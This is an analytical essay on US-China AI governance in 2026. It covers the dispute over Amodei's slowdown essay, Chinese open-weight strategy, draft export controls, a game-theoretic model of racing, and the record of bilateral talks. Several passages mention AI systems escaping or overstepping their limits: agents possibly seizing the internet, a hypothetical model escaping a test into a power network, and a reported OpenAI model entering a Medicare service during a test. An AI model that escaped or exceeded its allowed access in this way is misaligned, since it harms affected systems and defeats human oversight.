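WAICO could widen access to AI, but it is poorly placed to restrain frontier development. China is the only member with a developer near the frontier, and the agreement's published aims are general, such as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". WAICO's work since its founding is not well documented. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology-governance bodies had little success. She wants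 to see a broader range of countries join before concluding that WAICO is making progress.

### The dispute of September 2026

In an essay published on September 12, Dario Amodei warned that, without an agreement among researchers to slow down, large groups of AI agents might be able to seize control of the internet within six to twelve months. He added that pacing frontier AI development worldwide would require cooperation with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX later endorsed the essay, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

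The same essay warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. He also wanted it to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China.

The state-run *Global Times* replied on Sunday with an editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to curb China's AI. Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), a commentary carried the same day, began by saying that the essay seemed to argue against "involution" in the AI industry. Involution is the Chinese term for exhausting competition that leaves nobody better off, and Beijing campaigns against it at home. Chinese readers were thus familiar with the idea of rivals slowing down together,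 and the commentary attacked the motive behind it.

On Monday a reporter asked the foreign ministry about the essay. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Many reports presented this as the ministry's verdict on the essay, and it probably was, but the quoted sentence mentions neither Amodei nor pacing. The ministry also said that all parties should work together on AI, and it did not rule out talks about limits.

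### The Chinese argument at its strongest

State media mostly attacked Amodei's motives. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), for example, quotes an expert who called his claims "hostile" and "groundless". A better argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives, is that a freeze would lock in the existing ranking of developers, in which American companies hold the top places.

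The lead in computing power would not even stay fixed. At the end of 2025 the United States had roughly 14 million H100 equivalents and China 2 million, a ratio of 7 to 1. Suppose that all developers stopped training stronger models for a year, while chip factories kept working at their 2026 rate. If the United States received 72 percent of Nvidia's output, as it has of past deliveries, and China received only Huawei's, the totals would be about 31 million and 2.9 million. The ratio would be nearly 11 to 1 when training resumed. (This leaves out smuggled chips, which would help China, and Google's own chips, which would help the United States more.)

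Chinese companies also can't count on buying access to the best American models. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order was lifted within weeks, but it showed that Washington could cut off users abroad without warning. Anthropic argues in a separate essay on AI leadership that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment" and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Someone in Beijing who reads both essays can reasonably conclude that Anthropic wants China to slow down and stay behind.

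An agreement among leading companies to slow down also resembles a cartel. The companies would spend less on research, and their customers would have nowhere better to go. Amodei may not want a cartel, but regulators anywhere would be suspicious if the three largest sellers in an industry proposed to hold back new products together.

The main reply is that a common limit would not necessarily keep developers in their current order. If it capped capability, the leaders would have to stop first, and the others could continue until they reached the same level. Moonshot, for example, would catch up in about six months. Such a cap would help Chinese developers more than American ones, at least until someone lifted it. It would not close the gap in compute, so Beijing would still have reason to ask about chips.

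Loss of control would also harm China, whichever country's model caused it. Chinese officials therefore have reason to accept some disadvantage to avoid it, but little reason if they think the danger is distant. Supporters of chip controls also argue that a slowdown requires a large American lead, because a company can't risk pausing when a rival is close behind. That argument may persuade Americans, but it includes nothing for China in return for staying behind.

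The Chinese argument is strong against the package Amodei proposed but much weaker against an equal ceiling without new chip controls. It also explains why people who share his fears can reject his plan. In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing and says that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. But Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, in the same article, sees "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government.

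Chinese supporters of cooperation have mostly proposed steps that don't require anyone to slow down. At the 2025 conference Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive, called for joint basic research and regular talks on specific topics to build trust. The organisers' action plan recommended sharing information about threats and building platforms for safety tests that different countries would recognise. The organisers issued the plan in the conference's name rather than the central government's, so it committed no ministry. These proposals would do little to stop a race, but Beijing can accept them more easily because they would not make anyone's lead permanent.

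### Open weights as a remedy for monopoly

Many Chinese developers would rather break up the leading companies' control of AI than slow its development. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, argued for this in a blog post that spread widely in September 2026. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates Liu's description of two possible futures. In one, AI frees production and living standards rise for everyone. In the other, a few technology companies control most resources and only a tiny minority can use the best AI. To avoid the second, Liu wants "the most frontier intelligence" to reach everyone openly and cheaply, and he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it.

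Liu also expects that within a year AI will do his job as well as he does. He keeps working on AI because other companies would build the same models if he stopped. The American employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" reasoned from the same prisoner's dilemma, but they asked for a way to slow down together, while he asks for wider supply of AI.

Publishing weights gives users some independence. A government or bank that holds a copy can run it offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can switch it off. Cheung and Wang cite legal scholars who point out that the owner of a closed model, even a Chinese one, could still end the service. Foreign demand is also large. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen.

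The strategy also serves China's interests. Developers around the world improve the models for free, which partly makes up for the shortage of chips, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to models whose weights they can inspect. Law professor Zhang Huibin writes that countries which adopt the models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them. Schaefer likewise sees a chance for China to make other countries dependent on its technology. The strategy could therefore replace one monopoly with another, though a weaker one, because users keep the weights they have already downloaded.

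The companies also have commercial reasons to release their models openly. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but its managers changed their minds after DeepSeek's R1 succeeded. Zhipu's product director, Li Zixuan, said that openness made a company famous and brought in business later. He also said that Americans would not trust a Chinese company enough to send data to its servers, so the company had to open its models to enter that market.

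Free weights are also less useful to small users than they sound. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so just loading the model requires the memory of 18 H100 chips. Most people will have to rent it from a company with a data centre. Many companies can offer the same model, which keeps prices down, but the owners of the chips still decide who can run it.

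### The Chinese debate on the dangers

An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing model weights is safe because few people have the compute to run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China's security. The one country that does, the United States, has stronger models of its own, he said. This argument is reasonable for hostile states but weak for criminal groups, which might need only a few rented chips to search for software flaws. It also weakens the argument that publishing weights helps prevent monopoly, because publishing doesn't give power to many people if hardly anyone can run the models.

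Several Chinese scholars want limits. At a meeting held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property tribunal in May 2026, Gu Lingyun of Peking University shared the worry that developers cannot recall or trace published weights, although he also described open models as infrastructure that bears on China's sovereignty. At the same meeting Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

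1. Developers would register basic, general-purpose open technology with the regulator.
2. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls.
3. Core technology that affects national security would stay closed, with narrow exceptions.

Huang Li, another scholar, would ban publication of a model outright if its weights could help someone work out how to make parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or could help find flaws in computer systems. Under a strict reading, the second condition would cover almost any strong coding model, very likely including Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out.

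The idea of tiers soon spread beyond law journals, and by late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining it to the public. Earlier that month, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry was meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss curbs on foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank. In Shanghai, Xi praised open source while these talks were under way.

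### Export controls, closed models and concentration at home

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they planned to ban or restrict, 23 of them in AI. According to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026), the draft would ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure. It would restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed the parameter threshold. China generally requires a licence to export restricted technologies.

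A model's size is a crude measure of its danger, since new models often perform as well as older ones several times larger. Tencent's Hy4, which has 770 billion parameters, would need a licence only under the clause on capabilities. That clause will probably matter more as models become more efficient.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through an API, which lets customers send questions to a model on the developer's servers. Foreign customers could therefore keep paying to use the best Chinese models even if they could no longer own copies. Chinese scholars criticise the same kind of dependence on American models. The commerce ministry said the controls were needed to prevent misuse, keep AI under human control and protect national security. Three months earlier,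 Xi had opposed stretching the concept of national security too far.

The controls may turn out to be mild. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports the official position that the revision is routine and targets no country. How strict the controls are will depend largely on whether officials treat posting weights on a public website as an export, and on how readily they grant licences. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is making clear it can stop the flow of models, but isn't doing so. Even so, a government opposed to concentration in principle would probably not reserve the power to stop that flow for itself.

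Chinese companies are also divided over whether to publish their models. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba held back Qwen 3 Max while publishing most of the Qwen family. Chinese media described a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who wanted revenue from paid access. At Moonshot, researchers favoured open release and the marketing team preferred closed models, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. Companies with few customers have less to lose by publishing their models, so more Chinese developers may close theirs as they become successful. MiniMax already offers M4's most dangerous abilities only to a few approved Chinese institutions, which may be wise for safety but also leaves control of the strongest AI with few organisations.

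China's own AI industry is concentrated at the top. It had more than 6,200 companies in 2025, according to Xinhua, but in September 2026 only four Chinese developers (Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu) were within a year of the world record. Alibaba has been a large investor in Moonshot, much as Google has in Anthropic. Still, four independent teams publishing strong models create more competition than a single national champion would. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* also describes a diverse group of lesser-known open-weight developers.

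Officials can act against domestic monopolies, as they did in 2021 when the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its dominance in online retail. But the speeches on AI monopoly are aimed abroad, and some of the measures under discussion could strengthen the largest Chinese companies. The July talks included possible restrictions on funding for AI start-ups, according to RANE. A start-up that loses investors may have to stop training models, while Alibaba can fund its models from its other businesses.

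## Judging whether the leading developers could agree on limits

People who think the world could limit frontier AI often combine the evidence on concentration with the evidence on Chinese attitudes. Their argument has four steps:

1. Only a few developers would have to agree.
2. All of them answer to one of two governments.
3. Both governments fear losing control of AI.
4. The governments could therefore agree on limits and impose them on their companies.

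The evidence supports the claim that few developers would need to take part, but only for short agreements. Based on the figures for September 2026, a six-month pause would have needed five developers and a twelve-month pause ten. A permanent limit would eventually involve many more, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling.

All ten of those developers are American or Chinese, so two governments could in principle bind them to limits. The US government showed its power over companies in June 2026, when it blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5, and China drafted its own export controls on models in October. But neither government can recall weights that a company has already published.

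The claim about shared fear is the weakest. Xi Jinping often says that AI must stay under human control, but President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. A government that mainly fears its rival's AI has a reason to speed up, and it has a reason to slow down only if it also fears its own AI.

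Even if both governments wanted limits, an agreement would hold only if each preferred keeping it to breaking it. Game theorists have studied this problem using simplified models.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

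A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners, so if µ is large, a team gains little by dropping its precautions.

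Suppose two teams compete, µ and *e* are both 1, and nobody knows anyone's capability. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5 percent of the time, and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. Its rival has the same incentive, so both keep cutting safety until they reach 0.5. They stop there because a team that cut further, to 0.4, would lower its expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.24. With both teams at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50 percent instead of zero, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would be if both took full precautions.

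The same trade-off gives the general result. A small cut of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*). If that number is above 1, teams choose full safety. With five teams instead of two in the example, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

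The next table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to show the chance of disaster in a race where skill matters twice as much (µ = 2).

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

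More teams usually mean more danger, because each has a smaller chance of winning safely and so less to lose by neglecting safety. But more teams can reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. If µ, the importance of capability, is 4 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. Only weak teams neglect safety in that case, and a weak team rarely beats four others. Lower enmity reduces the risk whenever there is any.

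Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, but it keeps only as much safety as its lead over the second team allows. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.1, its safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. By this reasoning, the close contest between Anthropic and OpenAI should worry people at least as much as the contest between the United States and China, where the gap is wider.

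This seems to count against an agreement, because inspectors checking compliance would also learn who is ahead. But the teams in the model learn about each other's capability, not whether a rival has kept its precautions. Sheehan argues that leaders who know nothing about the other side's testing will assume the worst and race harder. Both points can be right, and together they favour inspections that reveal a lot about safety and little about capability. That is hard to arrange, because testing whether a model can design a pathogen reveals both.

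The race in the model happens only once, so nobody can punish a team that cuts corners or learn from a small accident. All teams draw their capability from the same range, although American developers have far more compute than Chinese ones. The model also assumes that the first team to finish takes everything, but a real winner might gain only a temporary lead. It treats precautions as only slowing a team down, though some Chinese companies seem to publish safety tests to win foreign customers. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a way out but don't model them or include governments. The model's percentages are therefore not forecasts, but the effects of hostility and close competition probably hold more widely.

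### Whether fewer parties make agreement easier

A small group has fewer relationships to manage (one between two parties, 45 among ten) and fewer suspects if someone breaks a rule. In the model, cheating is also much less tempting there. Suppose every team has promised full safety, µ and *e* are 1, and one team considers cheating. Cheating can raise its expected payoff from 0.50 to at most 0.54 against one honest rival, and from 0.20 to at most 0.36 against four.

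In the model, however, the value of winning is fixed, while in reality it may depend on the number of rivals. A country that breaks a pact with its only serious rival could end up alone in the lead, while a country that cheats on nine equally advanced rivals would have to worry about them cheating too. So each party could gain more by defecting when there are fewer of them, especially if a lead of a few months is decisive.

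A small group also gives each member a veto. A larger group could start without one country, but any agreement here needs both Washington and Beijing, so each can demand something in return. Beijing's obvious demand would be access to chips. Sheehan thinks American officials should refuse to trade chips for safety, and should walk away if that is all China wants, because a government that works on safety only as a concession will do it badly. That worry is reasonable for research and testing, which depend on effort, but less convincing for a limit that inspectors could check. Refusing the trade would also leave Washington with little to offer China, which the limit might keep behind the United States.

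A treaty between two governments could also depend in practice on the conduct of ten companies, some of which may know more about their models than the officials who signed it.

### Developers that have not signed

If the five developers within six months of the record had agreed in September 2026 to pause for a year, SpaceXAI, Meta and DeepSeek could have overtaken them. Each was 6.8 months behind the record, so at its usual pace it would have caught up in the seventh month and been more than five months ahead by the end of the pause. The five would have foreseen this and might not have agreed.

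Followers might slow down without a new leading model to copy, which would give the signers some extra time. The signers could also include an exit clause that would release them if an outsider reached their level. But any outsider could then end the agreement by catching up, and one that was already doing so would have no reason to stop.

Cloud companies could refuse to rent chips to developers that had not signed. That would work against a start-up without its own chips but not against Meta, which has plenty. Laws that bind every developer in both countries would work better, because they don't depend on guessing correctly who will catch up. They would still not cover developers in other countries. None of those developers is close to the limit now, but if it lasted for years, Mistral or a state-backed newcomer would have time to reach it.

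### The record of talks

American and Chinese officials have formally discussed AI risks since 2024, so their talks are a direct test of whether shared concern leads to commitments.

| Meeting | In official texts | Reported by Bessent |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | No joint statement | |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | China announces an intergovernmental dialogue on AI | The talks would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
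| Washington, September 2026 | Both governments announce a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | The countries expect to exchange methods of testing models before release |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | | Humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI |

Eva Dou of the Washington Post quoted an American official who said before the Geneva talks that the focus was on "how both sides define risk and safety". Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University, said the real test would be whether the talks continued, according to *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*. The talks did not continue, and in September Xiao (2026) called the gap of more than two years remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

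In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is still the most specific result that both sides have put in writing. The statement covers only that decision and allows AI to detect missiles or recommend targets, so *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* overstates it by describing it as an agreement to limit the integration of AI into control systems for nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on red lines.

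Accounts of the Beijing summit differ more. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, by Concordia AI, reports that China's foreign ministry announced a "constructive exchange" and a dialogue without specifying its scope. Bessent called the AI talks one of the meeting's three most important achievements. He told an interviewer that the countries would set up a protocol so that non-state actors "don't get ahold of these models", as quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. He also expected talks within four to eight weeks, but in September Xiao was still writing about the long gap.

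*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the nearly identical texts that the two governments published in September. The White House version refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese version uses "AI" in both places. SI is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the difference may be only in wording, but neither text defines an incident. By mid-November, no public document explained who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Both governments had promised the next exchange for November but had not announced a separate date for it.

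Before the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, but China's public summary did not list that topic. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development. At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

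Bessent described the military understanding to CNBC the next day. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version would leave small strikes to machines. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Bessent's account is best treated as one participant's summary of a conversation.

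This record gives more hope for talks than for limits. The governments went from silence to an agreed channel for talks within five months, during a dispute over chips. But they have written nothing that restricts what a company may train, and their only two reported points of agreement on the use of AI concern weapons.

### What different agreements would need

Chinese specialists mostly recommend narrow agreements. Xiao, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua, considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and proposes technical exchanges on testing, exercises based on hypothetical incidents, and a way to communicate about real ones. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would accept exchanges on similar topics if they are mutual, but says China would refuse to be "folded passively" into rules the United States had written alone.

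| | Incident warnings | Keeping dangerous models from non-state actors | Limits on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | The other side will not exploit a warning | The other side will enforce rules on its own companies | The other side is not training in secret |
| Verification | Little, since a missed warning may come to light later | Outsiders can test models that are on sale or published | Counts of chips, monitoring of data centres and access to laboratories |
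| Agencies | Staff who can answer at any hour and diagnose a fault | A regulator that can stop a release | Inspectors in both countries and officials who can stop a training run |

Incident warnings need the least trust, because each government wants to avoid mistaking a malfunction for an attack. Suppose an American model escapes during a test and enters a Chinese power company's network. Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from the United States, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation, but only if Beijing believed it. EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and how to respond.

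The US government also can't warn anyone about an incident that a company hasn't reported. An OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during a test in June 2026. Australia's government learned of this only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A useful channel would therefore require domestic rules that make developers report incidents within hours.

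Both governments have reason to keep dangerous models from terrorists and criminals, and outsiders can test published models to partly check whether they are doing so. Limits would affect Chinese companies more, because they publish the strongest open-weight models, and the surest way to keep a strong model from criminals is not to publish its weights. Cai warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, but Beijing's draft export controls suggest that it may restrict some of them for its own reasons.

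Limits on development are harder to check because a training run can be hidden. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China is almost five times the number needed for a training run to pass California's compute threshold in about four weeks. A secret run would not be easy, because the smuggled chips may be scattered among many buyers and a large data centre uses enough electricity to attract attention. But inspectors who visited only declared sites could not rule one out.

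A limit on compute would also have to tighten as algorithms improve, because inspectors can't monitor those improvements the way they can count chips. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed to reach a given capability every eight months, a fixed limit would allow models after two years that would have taken eight times as much compute at the start. The two governments would have to renegotiate the limit repeatedly or agree on a formula in advance.

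No agency in either country is ready for this work, since the institutes that can test models have no authority to give orders. Bessent's Treasury has been the most visible American participant in the talks, and the two sides discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trade negotiators have useful access to their leaders, but they also handle tariffs and chips, so a quarrel over either could stop the safety talks. Kimmel recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that unrelated issues derailed some earlier efforts and that others turned into airings of grievances.

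Sheehan's alternative is "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its own models safer because its security requires it, and the two would share some methods. He would share a technique even with an adversary if it made models 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. In a long technical conversation, officials could judge whether the other side understood a risk and had worked on it, so they would not have to trust each other's promises. According to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), an unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua has similarly lasted through "mutual interest, not mutual trust".

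Parallel safety would not stop a race, and Sheehan accepts that it may not be enough. A company that could gain a decisive lead by dropping its precautions would still be tempted to do so, even if it knew that its rivals understood the danger. But parallel safety could make later limits more practical, because it would train people in both governments to test models and explain the results to each other. Those skills take years to build, and negotiators would need them soon after a serious accident, when both governments might suddenly want an agreement.
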